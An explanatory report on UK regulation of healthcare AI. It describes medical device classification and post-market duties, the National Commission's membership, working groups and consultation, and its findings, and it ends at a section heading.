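# The UK National Commission's plan for regulating AI in healthcare

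## How UK law treated healthcare AI before the report

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare as an independent advisory body in September 2025. On 10 September 2026 the Commission published 44 recommendations for changing how the UK approves, monitors and uses healthcare AI. The government accepted all of them on 6 October in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The NHS already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers. A central proposal is to monitor such products throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

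The Commission can only advise, so the existing law stays in force until Parliament, ministers or the MHRA change it. The UK has no separate statute for medical AI. AI products that count as medical devices fall under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also cover pacemakers and glucose monitors. Other AI products fall outside device law, though rules on data protection and patient safety may still apply to them.

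The 2002 Regulations put three European directives into UK law, as the MHRA explains in *Regulating medical devices in the UK*. The most important for software is a 1993 directive on general medical devices. The EU has replaced it with a regulation that took effect in May 2021, after the post-Brexit transition period had ended, so the new regulation never became law in Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland). Great Britain therefore still sorts medical software into risk classes using rules based on the 1993 directive.

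### What makes software a medical device

The 2002 Regulations define a medical device as any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings. The MHRA lists the main purposes in its *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), for makers of software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. They include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, doing much the same for injuries, and investigating or modifying the anatomy or a bodily process.

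Much depends on what the manufacturer intends a device to do. *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* define this "intended purpose" as the use stated in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials, so a claim on a website or in an advert counts as well as one in the manual.

The MHRA illustrates this with two programs that both summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient in exactly the same way. The one advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment planning is a medical device, while the one sold as help with paperwork is not. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not exempt a program from being a medical device if its manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

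Software does not fall under device law just because a hospital uses it. A program that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but it is not a device, because the doctor supplies the judgement. The test does not depend on the kind of technology, so it is the same for a product built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, as for a simple calculator. The MHRA does, however, expect the manufacturer of a language model product to design it to keep to its stated purpose.

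Manufacturers make the first judgement about whether their product is a medical device. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, a guidance website that several health regulators run together, describes this decision as the developer's responsibility. The government's *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain* defines the manufacturer as the person or company that puts the product on the market in its own name, so a firm that sells someone else's algorithm under its own brand takes on the legal duties. The MHRA wants manufacturers to reassess whether the product is a medical device each time they change it, because a new feature can turn an administrative tool into one.

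### The route to market

Suppose a company in Leeds has trained a program to read chest X-rays. The company first states the program's intended purpose, which is to help radiologists find possible lung cancers on adults' X-rays by marking suspicious areas and giving a probability of cancer for each. Because this is diagnosis, the program is a medical device. The company will have to show that it is safe and works for this purpose. A hospital that used it on children's X-rays would be going beyond the stated purpose.

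Next the company determines the product's risk class, using criteria in an annex to the 1993 directive. The four classes, from lowest risk to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Two of the annex's rules matter most for software that listens, reads or calculates. Rule 10 puts a device for diagnosis in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and Rule 12 assigns Class I to any powered device or software that no other rule covers.

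Under the MHRA's guidance, software can allow direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for one, or if its manufacturer claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The Leeds company makes that claim openly. The reader's probabilities may well count as decisive information too, if radiologists are supposed to rely on them when deciding what happens to the patient next. The reader therefore belongs in Class IIa. Rule 10 reserves Class IIb for riskier products, such as monitors of vital signs where a sudden change could put the patient in immediate danger, and equipment that emits X-rays for diagnosis or controls the machines that do. The reader only receives a finished image, so Class IIb does not apply.

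A device's class determines how much checking it gets before sale, as set out in *Medical devices*, the government's guidance on conformity assessment. It also determines how often the manufacturer must write a report on the device's safety after it goes on sale, under *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*.

| Risk class | Check before sale | Regular safety report once in use |
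|---|---|---|
| I | The manufacturer declares conformity itself. An approved body checks only sterility or a measuring function, if the device has one. | Within 3 years, then at least every 3 years |
| IIa | An approved body tests products or batches, or audits production, final inspection or the full quality system. | Within 2 years, then at least every 2 years |
| IIb | An approved body audits the full quality system, or examines the device type and adds a narrower check from the Class IIa list. | Within 1 year, then at least every year |
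| III | As for IIb, but an audit of the full quality system must include the design dossier. | As for IIb, and the approved body must review each report |

Because the software is in Class IIa, the company must sign a declaration of conformity and also apply to an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA designates to check devices. If the software had been in Class I, the company could have signed its own declaration and registered the device without an outside check of the evidence. The company can choose from four kinds of assessment for Class IIa. An audit of its full quality system probably suits software best, since every copy of a program is the same and there are no batches to sample.

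An approved body reviews the clinical and scientific data, how the company makes the product, and its quality management system, according to *Medical devices*, the government's companion page on legal requirements. Most manufacturers prepare by following international standards, usually ISO 13485 for quality management and ISO 14971 for risk management, although neither is compulsory. If the Leeds company has too little clinical evidence, it may have to run a clinical investigation and notify the MHRA. During that study, the reader would be labelled "exclusively for clinical investigation" and carry no mark of approval.

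When the approved body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The company can then put the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark on the reader, with the approved body's number below it, and register the device with the MHRA. Selling an unregistered device of any class in Great Britain is unlawful. A manufacturer based abroad must appoint a "UK responsible person", who registers the device, keeps its technical documents ready for the MHRA and passes on complaints. If the manufacturer breaks the rules, the responsible person must end the relationship and tell the MHRA.

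The MHRA licenses medicines directly, but on this route it does not itself decide whether the reader is accurate enough to sell. For devices, it appoints and supervises the approved bodies, keeps the register, and acts against products already on the market.

Around 90% of devices in British hospitals carry the EU's CE mark, according to the figure the MHRA gave when it opened a consultation on accepting that mark indefinitely. A manufacturer with a CE mark has satisfied EU law, where necessary through an EU-recognised "notified body", and can register the device and sell it in Great Britain without a second assessment. This arrangement was due to end by 30 June 2030, but on 21 October 2026 the government and the MHRA confirmed that they would drop the end date. *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (Law, 2026) reported that the decision effectively shelves the plan to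 make CE-marked products obtain a separate British mark. In InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, Elaine Gemmell, a regulatory specialist at the organisation, welcomed the end of dual approval as "hugely significant" for manufacturers. The change still needs legislation and parliamentary approval, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026).

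The 90% figure covers all kinds of devices, and the share among AI products may differ. If it is similar, tougher British checks before sale would reach only a minority of the AI that NHS patients encounter, and regulation would depend more on rules that apply after sale. The checks before sale may also change soon. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) impact assessment, published the day before the Commission's report, covers proposed changes to the licensing of medical devices.

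### What manufacturers must do after sale

Device law covers a digital product throughout its lifecycle, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Understanding UK MDR 2002 regulations for medical devices*. The duties after sale became much more specific on 16 June 2025, when new rules on post-market surveillance took effect in Great Britain. The MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025) says the rules apply to devices that reach the market from that date, whether they carry the UKCA or the CE mark.

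The Leeds company must now run a surveillance system for the reader, based on a written plan. The plan must state how long the company expects the reader to perform as intended, and how it will collect information on incidents, complaints, users' experience and similar products. It must also include thresholds at which the company will re-examine its risk analysis, and a statistical method for telling a real rise in incidents from chance variation. The information collected must be good enough to describe how the reader actually performs and to compare it with rival products.

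The most useful part of the 2024 Regulations for diagnostic AI may be their definition of an incident. It covers malfunctions, side-effects, poor design or instructions, and wrong results from a diagnostic device that inform a decision about treatment. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the patient goes home because the clean result reassured the radiologist, that is an incident even though the software ran as written. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, even indirectly, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health.

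The company must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the device, or a reasonable possibility of one. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the company becomes aware of the problem:

- 2 days for a serious threat to public health
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health
- 15 days for any other serious incident, where the limit used to be 30

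A full investigation and a final report follow. Before withdrawing or correcting a version of the reader, the company must send the MHRA the conclusions of a risk assessment and a draft of the safety notice for users, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. If it takes such action abroad but not in Great Britain, it must also tell the MHRA and explain why.

Some faults show up only across many cases. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, for example, the X-ray reader might miss slightly more tumours on the new images without any single miss looking unusual. The company must report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents if it considers that the increase could seriously affect its risk analysis. Makers of in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood, must also report when expected wrong results rise significantly above the level in their instructions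 for use. This extra duty does not apply to the X-ray reader, because it is a general medical device.

As a Class IIa device, the reader needs an updated safety report every two years. The report sets out what the surveillance has found, how many copies are in use, and what kind of population they serve. The company sends it to its approved body, and must give it to the MHRA within three working days if asked. These duties all fall on the manufacturer, and none requires the hospital to measure how well the reader performs on its own patients. What the company knows therefore depends on what hospitals notice and pass on, which is one reason the Commission looked beyond device law.

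### Who else checks healthcare AI

A UKCA or CE mark makes the AI reader lawful to sell. Other bodies and standards cover whether an NHS hospital should buy it and how staff should use it, and some of these also apply to AI that is not a medical device.

- The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether a technology works well enough, and offers enough value for money, for the NHS to use it.
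- NHS England's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that put a system to use, require each side to identify hazards, record how it controls them and give a named clinician responsibility for the work.
- The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals, GP practices and care homes in England. It judges the safety of the care, including care that relies on AI, and does not approve products.
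- Professional regulators set standards of conduct and can restrict or end a person's right to practise. The General Medical Council covers doctors, and the Health and Care Professions Council covers radiographers. The body that oversees these regulators has brought them together to discuss AI, as it describes in the Professional Standards Authority's *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026).
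- The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which governs how a developer obtains patients' scans for training and what happens to them when a hospital runs the software.
- The Health Research Authority oversees research in the NHS. Where research ends and ordinary use begins is not always obvious with AI, and the HRA (2026) told the Commission that the line needed to be clearer.

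The Leeds company therefore has more work to do after certification. A hospital that wants the program will ask for the company's safety file, write its own, assess the risks to patients' data and decide what radiologists should do when they disagree with the program. If a patient comes to harm, product liability and negligence law determine who pays, as the barrister Robert Kellar outlines in the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

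### Northern Ireland and the devolved health systems

Northern Ireland follows EU device law under the Windsor Framework, the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU on trade there. The EU's newer regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has its own rules for sorting software into risk classes and requires devices to have a CE mark. The Leeds company could therefore sell a reader with only a UKCA mark to hospitals in Cardiff and Glasgow, but to sell it in Belfast it would need a CE mark and an authorised representative in Northern Ireland or the EU.

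The company could ask a UK notified body to assess the reader for Northern Ireland, and the reader would then carry a "UKNI" mark beside the CE mark. The EU does not accept that combination, so the company would need another assessment before selling in Dublin. The June 2025 surveillance duties do not apply in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU's duties instead, but manufacturers still report incidents there to the MHRA.

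Scotland and Wales share England's device law but run their own health services. The Care Quality Commission covers only England. Healthcare Improvement Scotland, Healthcare Inspectorate Wales and Northern Ireland's Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority do comparable work elsewhere in the UK. NHS England's safety standards and its guidance on AI note-taking are also written for England. A change to the 2002 Regulations can therefore cover all of Great Britain, but changing how hospitals choose and supervise AI across the UK requires separate decisions in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

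## Who sat on the Commission and how it worked

The Commission grew out of two government plans: the 10 Year Health Plan for England, which covers the future of the NHS, and the Life Sciences Sector Plan, which covers the medicines and health technology industries. In both, the government committed to making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, supported by new rules for medical devices, according to the MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026).

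The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. In the launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025), ministers presented it as a way to get new AI tools to NHS patients quickly and safely. Its more urgent job was to help clarify the rules for software that drafts notes from consultations.

The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the government on rules for new technology, had already proposed some of the ideas the Commission took up. It had recommended faster access to AI devices, with more of the evidence coming after deployment, and a public register of every AI device on the UK market. According to extracts from the government's replies in the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE*, the government accepted the first idea outright but the second only in principle. It had no plans to make publishing a device's intended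 use a legal duty.

### A remit to advise

The Commission's stated purpose was to advise the MHRA on "a new regulatory framework" for healthcare AI. It was a non-statutory body, meaning no Act of Parliament created it or gave it powers.

The Commission's advice still carried weight from the start. In the launch announcement, a year before the Commission had made any recommendations, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, promised that the agency "will act on the recommendations of the Commission". The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that commissioners heard at the January 2026 meeting that ministers would provide the support needed to carry out the recommendations.

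The Commission's remit also grew. The launch announcement was mostly about the MHRA's own rules. By the time the Commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), it was advising the whole government on subjects that included clinical practice, accountability and how healthcare organisations govern their use of AI.

### The members

The Commission began with 12 members and had 14 by late November 2025. The chair, Alastair Denniston, is a consultant eye doctor in Birmingham and a professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. He also runs CERSI-AI, a research centre on the regulation of AI and digital health, and is a non-executive director of the Health Research Authority (*HRA supporting new National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2025). The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a practising GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner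 for England, whose job is to promote the safety of medicines and medical devices and the importance of patients' views on safety.

The other 12 came from several fields, and some belonged to more than one:

- Three more practising clinicians: the GP Vish Ratnasuriya, the neurologist Paul Goldsmith and the American radiologist Barry Stein.
- Three academics: Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, Cathie Sudlow, who studies population health at Edinburgh, and Gabriella Spinelli, who directs a centre for regulatory science at Brunel.
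- Two heads of British health organisations: Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a think tank, and Richard Stubbs of Health Innovation Yorkshire & Humber.
- One specialist in law and technology, Richard Susskind.
- Three heads of bodies with an international or foreign base: Raymond Chua of Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, Brian Anderson of the US-based Coalition for Health AI, and Ricardo Baptista Leite of HealthAI, an international agency.

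The mix impressed at least one member. Ratnasuriya (2025), in *Between Innovation and Integrity*, admitted to impostor syndrome at the first meeting.

Patients were less well represented. Hughes spoke for their interests as part of her public office, but no commissioner's listed post was with a patients' charity. Large technology companies had no seat among the 14 either, although the launch announcement had named Google and Microsoft as sources of expertise. Lawrence came closest to an industry member, since he was chief scientist of the company Trent AI and held a professorship named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Anderson promised to bring "the voice of the private sector". Most of the companies took part through the working groups.

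### The four working groups

The working groups discussed each topic before the commissioners did. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists the organisations represented in the groups as of March 2026.

| Working group | Chair | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Whitehall | Lawrence Tallon | 13 | Care Quality Commission, NICE, NHS England, UK AI Security Institute |
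| Devolved Authorities | Cathie Sudlow | 9 | Scottish and Welsh governments, two Northern Ireland departments |
| Health Systems | Henrietta Hughes | 31 | General Medical Council, hospital trusts, National Voices, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Technology | Neil Lawrence | 31 | Google, Apple, Anthropic, Microsoft AI, Palantir, Skin Analytics |

National Voices, a coalition of health charities, represented patients' organisations in the Health Systems group. That group also included BSI and TÜV SÜD, which both run approved bodies and so earn money from checking devices before sale. The Technology group included global firms, small British makers of medical AI, trade associations, consultancies, a law firm and an investor.

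### From the first meeting to the report

The core group met monthly. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) of the first meeting, on 15 October, describe introductions and a short paper on what good regulation would look like. After that, subjects went first to the working groups, then to the commissioners with the groups' feedback and a discussion paper. The MHRA used the results in its policy work.

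In November the commissioners reviewed the bodies that already check healthcare AI. According to the MHRA's minutes, they agreed that uncertainty over legal liability was a significant obstacle to its use. In December they discussed oversight of products after sale. The December minutes also cover a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that might match human health professionals in many areas. Commissioners wanted to prepare regulation for such systems immediately, so that the NHS could deploy them quickly and safely.

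In January the Commission turned to approval before sale. In February members debated "earned autonomy", a lighter route to market for manufacturers with a strong safety record. They disagreed about its merits, and the chair stressed that it was only a prompt for discussion, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) of that meeting. In March they discussed whether well-prepared hospitals should get early access to new AI, and how manufacturers might agree changes to a device in advance, according to that month's minutes. They planned to cover professional practice and AI agents in April and to consider the recommendations in May.

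A programme of research and consultation ran alongside the meetings. The Commission's *Research Engagement Report* describes the activities below, and the attendance figure for the public workshops comes from the MHRA.

| Activity | Dates | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation surveys | July to October 2025 | 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff |
| Health Foundation poll, using an Ipsos panel | December 2025 | 2,214 adults |
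| Call for evidence | 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 761 responses from individuals and organisations |
| Industry roundtable with techUK | 2 February 2026 | 8 organisations |
| Roundtables with professional bodies | February to March 2026 | 117 people from 31 organisations |
| National Voices online workshops | March 2026 | 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability |
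| Liability roundtable with the Ada Lovelace Institute | 18 March 2026 | 18 organisations |
| Public workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York | March to April 2026 | 78 people |
| Online public question session | 20 May 2026 | 363 people watching live |

The call for evidence was about whether the current rules needed reform. About a third of the responses came from patients and the public (Hughes, *Shaping the future of healthcare*, MHRA MedRegs blog, 2026). The polls and workshops covered what people would accept from AI in their care. The Health Foundation also reviewed published studies of public attitudes and of the harms AI might cause. The Commission drew on the MHRA's AI Airlock, a scheme that uses real products to test how rules could work.

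When the Commission reported, the MHRA announced that it had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, the largest exercise of its kind on regulating healthcare technology in the UK. The announcement gave no breakdown, but the surveys and the poll had 12,241 respondents in total. If the MHRA's figure includes them, about nine in ten of those people filled in a questionnaire. Only around 220 people, plus the delegates at the techUK and Ada Lovelace roundtables, took part in a workshop or roundtable where they could question the options and weigh one aim against another. Most of the fieldwork for the largest survey, part of an annual series that began in 2023, took place before the Commission first met.

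By the end of January, the commissioners had agreed that moving part of the burden of proof to the period after sale, with stronger oversight, could balance safety and innovation better. They had seen some polling by then, but the call for evidence was still open and neither set of workshops had begun. They still had several months to change their minds, but the consultation served more to test this central idea than to produce it.

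In March the chair expected to publish the report in early summer. By 18 May, when Denniston briefed an NHS England committee, the date had moved to September (Dash, 2026, *Board Committee updates*). The Commission spent the summer testing its draft recommendations with interested groups, especially on liability and implementation.

### How independent was it?

The MHRA, Tallon's agency, was involved at almost every stage of the Commission's work. It set up the Commission, provided its secretariat, commissioned research for it and oversaw the work. Tallon chaired a working group and contributed to at least three of the first six meetings, although he was not a commissioner. Goldsmith was both a commissioner and a non-executive director of the MHRA. Tallon welcomed the Commission's final report as "authoritative and independent", but at the launch Sudlow called the body "this MHRA-led Commission",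 and the MHRA's summary of the call for evidence describes Denniston and Hughes as chairing it "on behalf of the MHRA".

Because the MHRA hosted the Commission, commissioners could ask officials how a proposal would fit existing rules, and the agency understood the reasoning behind the advice, much of which it would have to carry out. This closeness is more of a problem where the Commission advised on the MHRA's own position. One of its main recommendations was to give the MHRA stronger enforcement powers. That may well be right, but the Commission's support adds little to the case, which has to rest on evidence that the present powers fall short.

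There was a similar overlap in the research, because the Health Foundation ran the surveys, evidence reviews and public workshops while its chief executive sat on the Commission that used the results. Commissioners and working group members were unpaid, so they had no fee to lose, but taking part was easier for people whose employers could spare them.

Industry's influence is harder to trace, because the minutes rarely attribute an opinion to a named member. Many firms in the Technology group had a direct interest in the outcome. Heidi AI sells note-taking software, one of the first products on the Commission's agenda. Newton's Tree monitors AI systems in NHS hospitals, and its chief executive praised the recommendation to monitor AI continuously, which could bring the company more work. The trade association techUK (2026) matched six of the ten main findings from the call for evidence to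 positions in its own submission, and told its members that industry's priorities were "well represented".

That overlap is weak evidence that companies captured the Commission. The findings summarised responses from patients, clinicians and hospitals as well as companies, and many of these other respondents also wanted better monitoring and clearer liability. In March, commissioners insisted that early access must not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their products are safe and improve patients' outcomes. Companies are also unlikely to have sought the proposal for tougher enforcement.

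The MHRA's *Corporate Conflicts of Interest Annual Compliance Report 2025/26* sets out how the agency planned to handle conflicts of interest on the Commission. Commissioners would declare their interests on appointment, every year and at each discussion. Every Commission publication would include any declared interests, and members would leave discussions that directly concerned their own interests. The MHRA's conflicts group supported these measures and asked for an update once the Commission had been at work for a while.

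None of the minutes from October to March records a declaration of interest or anyone leaving a discussion, and the *Research Engagement Report* lists no interests, perhaps because nobody declared any. The minutes give each commissioner's main posts, such as Goldsmith's seat on the MHRA's board and Lawrence's job at Trent AI, but not their shareholdings, consultancy fees or research grants. The MHRA (2025) publishes a separate document of declared interests for its own board.

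## What the Commission found wrong with the current rules

According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the Commission concluded that the regulation and assurance of healthcare AI must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". Proportionate regulation would check riskier products more closely, so a program that looks for cancer would get more scrutiny than one that tracks sleep. Lifecycle regulation would continue for as long as anyone uses the product. Device law now places nearly all duties on the manufacturer, and a system-wide approach would also give duties to hospitals, professionals and regulators.

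### Why a single approval falls short

The Commission's reasoning starts with the products that legislators wrote device law for, which it described as "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on a health technology news site. An approved body that examines the design of a hip implant, for example, can expect the thousandth implant to match the first, and an implant sold in Leeds to match one sold in Truro. AI products can differ from this pattern in several ways.

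AI products may change after approval. If the Leeds company retrained its X-ray reader every few months to cut false alarms, and one update also made it miss more small tumours, the approved body's evidence would describe a version that no hospital still runs. The Commission also found that the current rules make frequent updates difficult, so a company might leave an older, worse version in use. Generative AI is harder to check because it can give different answers to the same question. Companies at the techUK roundtable pointed out that traditional checks rely on predictable behaviour, according to the Commission's *Research Engagement Report*.

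Even an unchanged product may perform differently from one hospital to the next. If an AI X-ray reader was trained mostly on people who had never had tuberculosis, it might mistake old tuberculosis scars for tumours. A hospital with many patients who have these scars would get far more false alarms than the company expected from its tests, even though the product's certificate would be the same. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of the monitoring company Newton's Tree, said in the MHRA's announcement of the report that performance can change once a system is in routine use.

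Results also depend on staff and workflow. Radiologists at one hospital might study each X-ray before they see the software's marks, while a tired doctor on a night shift at another might see the marks first and accept a clean result without looking much further. The second hospital could miss more cancers, and testing the software alone would not reveal this. Professional bodies warned the Commission about this tendency to trust a machine too much, known as automation bias. They thought it was worse under time pressure and when a system seemed to have official backing, and that junior staff might not feel able to challenge the system.

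Other medical devices also depend on staff, and a hip implant does better with a good surgeon. But the X-ray reader affects patients only through what doctors do with its output, so the hospital's choices matter a great deal. The main argument for giving the hospital duties as well is that the manufacturer cannot set the hospital's rota or train its locums.

There is much less evidence on how often these problems harm patients. The Health Foundation searched for research on the harms of healthcare AI for the Commission, found 267 records, and included 16 studies in its review. It also interviewed four experts, and concluded that real-world evidence was limited. The Commission's criticisms of the current rules are therefore based mostly on how AI works and on what people who make and use it have noticed. This is a reasonable basis for collecting better data, but it does not show how many patients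 the current rules have failed to protect.

### The call for evidence

The largest body of opinion on the current rules came from the Commission's call for evidence, which closed on 2 February 2026. The MHRA (2026) published a summary of the 761 responses in June. Of the 749 respondents who said whether they were individuals or organisations, 511 (68%) were individuals and 238 (32%) were organisations. Most of the individuals were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. Among the organisations, 62% did not develop healthcare AI and 16% already had an AI product on the market.

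One set of questions covered whether the current framework was sufficient in five areas. The table shows the share of respondents who disagreed or strongly disagreed that it was sufficient in each.

| Area | All respondents | Range across the main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58% to 81% |
| Data governance and privacy | 61% | 37% (industry) to 82% (patients and public) |
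| Transparency | 71% | 54% (industry) to 83% (patients and public) |
| Requirements for clinical evidence | 61% | 57% to 65% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61% to 68% |

The main groups were patients and the public, healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry. In each group, more respondents were unhappy with the rules than content with them, except on data, where 48% of industry respondents were content and 37% were not. Between 77% and 88% of each group also saw gaps or more serious problems in the law on liability.

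A respondent who called the rules insufficient did not necessarily want stricter ones. When the MHRA asked how the framework affected innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More healthcare professionals called it loose than restrictive (52% to 37%), while more healthcare providers called it restrictive than loose (48% to 38%).

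Some respondents found the rules both inadequate and restrictive. BCS's *MHRA call for evidence*, the response from the professional body for computing, strongly disagreed that the rules were sufficient on safety, transparency or surveillance, but also called them somewhat restrictive. It explained that a framework based on traditional devices does not address software that adapts. Such a framework can plausibly be slow and still miss the real risks.

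This helps explain why the Commission chose the word "proportionate". Patients can take it to mean more scrutiny of dangerous products, and companies can take it to mean less scrutiny of harmless ones. techUK asked for separate regulatory routes for lower-risk and higher-risk uses. Patients and companies may stop agreeing once someone has to decide which products belong in each group.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

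The respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance or a commercial stake are more likely than others to answer a regulator's questions. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of the share of British patients or doctors who think the safety rules are insufficient. Each response counted once, whether it came from Microsoft, the British Medical Association or a single patient, so more responses from companies would probably have lowered the figure.

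Some respondents were also judging rules they did not know well. The MHRA found that some healthcare professionals were unaware that its Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines, already covers medical devices, including those with AI. The surveillance rules were especially hard to judge because the stricter version took effect only in June 2025, and the earliest deadline for a regular safety report under it was still four months away when the call closed.

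The wording may have influenced the answers too. In its launch announcement, the MHRA asked whether the rules needed "updating to keep pace with new technology". The question on surveillance prompted respondents to consider AI that keeps learning or updating after release. Many respondents then wrote that the rules did not suit changing products, partly because the wording had suggested it.

The responses are more informative where groups with opposing interests agree. Most industry respondents said that the requirements for clinical evidence and surveillance were insufficient, although companies would bear much of the cost of stricter ones. Some may have answered out of self-interest, since a company with strong evidence gains when its rivals have to produce some. Still, the responses suggest that support for change extends beyond worried patients. The MHRA presented its summary as a neutral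 description of opinions, not as a verdict on how well the regulatory system performs.

Das-Gupta and Begley (2026), in *Aligning vision and reality*, agreed that the framework suits static devices better than adaptive AI, but found little in the summary about cost-effectiveness or value in practice. Without that, they argued, the NHS could approve products that are technically sound but achieve little. Their criticism is partly about how far regulation should extend, because NICE already assesses value for money separately from the safety checks. Both lead digital work at Health Innovation Network South London, which had responded to the call.

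### Tallon's four assumptions

On 30 June 2026, ten weeks before the Commission reported, the MHRA's chief executive gave Parliament a broader explanation of why AI strains the existing system. The transcript appears in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). Lawrence Tallon told the committee that regulators had historically worked from four assumptions, and that AI would significantly change all of them:

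- Development takes a long time. A medicine needs many years to reach the market, but AI products develop much faster.
- Entering the market is expensive. A new medicine costs hundreds of millions of pounds or even billions, which is not true of medical software.
- The product is static. A conventional drug does the same thing before and after its licence, and AI may not.
- Most products treat fairly common diseases. Developers now increasingly aim medicines and software at smaller groups of patients.

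All four assumptions fit medicines better than devices. Tallon acknowledged that when he arrived in April 2025, the agency was well set up to regulate medicines but much less mature in regulating devices and AI. His third assumption is closest to the Commission's argument.

The first two assumptions are more about workload. If software is quick and cheap to develop, the MHRA can expect many more products, including some from small companies with little experience of regulation. Tallon said the agency had grown from about 1,075 staff at its lowest point to about 1,600, and would need to keep growing. The fourth assumption is about evidence. A company whose product is for a rare condition can test it on only a few patients before sale, so more of the evidence has to come from later use.

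Tallon did not want to prejudge the Commission, but he expected three big changes. Regulators would give more weight to the harm of holding back useful technology. They would put less emphasis on approval before sale and more on repeated checks afterwards, helped by software that can report on its own performance in real time. They would also look beyond the product, at whether the professional understands it, the hospital can control for changes in its performance, and the developer maintains it. The last two changes closely match the "lifecycle-based" and "system-wide" parts of the Commission's conclusion.

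### Is "overhaul" a fair word?

In the call for evidence, between 54% and 59% of healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry respondents chose "significant reform", which meant making substantial changes to the current framework. Among patients and the public, 34% chose significant reform and 35% chose a "complete overhaul", which meant replacing the framework entirely. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* attributed the patient and public figures to respondents in general, which makes support for a complete overhaul look broader than it was.

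*AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, summarised the responses as a call for significant reform but not a complete overhaul. That fits three of the four groups but omits the even split among patients. It also describes what respondents wanted, and gives little indication of whether the existing law was adequate.

The current rules could arguably deal with much of the problem. In *Innovation in the NHS*, Lord Winston, a member of the committee, asked Tallon about a radiology program that detects prostate cancer very well but does not work at all for breast cancer. Tallon replied that what mattered most was the program's intended use, which is already central to the 2002 Regulations. Lord Winston was not satisfied, because such software keeps changing. Tallon then described an addition to the existing approach, in which plans set out in advance how much a product may change before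 it needs a new assessment.

The government had earlier taken a similar position on differences between patients and hospitals. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the MHRA's reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, said that the general requirements of the 2002 Regulations already cover bias and poor performance in new settings. Manufacturers must produce evidence on both for the intended use, and the MHRA would provide guidance. On this view, manufacturers already have the duty, but there is no reliable way to find out whether their evidence still holds in a particular hospital several years later.

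The Commission's plan is therefore a "significant reform" of device law rather than an overhaul in the strict sense used in the call for evidence. Manufacturers would still state an intended purpose, and products would still fall into risk classes, although the Commission wants to revise the classes and the definition of a device. "Overhaul" is easier to defend in a looser sense, since the MHRA used "major overhaul" in 2025 to describe the new surveillance rules alone. The proposals for hospitals and their staff are a bigger departure, because they would extend regulation to matters that device law has mostly not covered.

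### The report's three chapters

The report, which the MHRA published online, has three chapters:

- "Proportionate lifecycle regulation" deals mainly with the product. It covers which software counts as a device, how to classify it, staged routes to market, updates, monitoring and enforcement. It also addresses the many AI products whose makers place them in Class I without an outside check.
- "System-wide responsibility and safe management" deals with the organisations and people around the product. It proposes a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI, and contracts that state which risks the manufacturer and the hospital will each control.
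- "Trust, transparency and predictability" covers what patients and staff should know about the AI involved in care, how the public can take part in decisions, and how developers can get advice from regulators early on.

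## Which software counts as a medical device, and in which risk class

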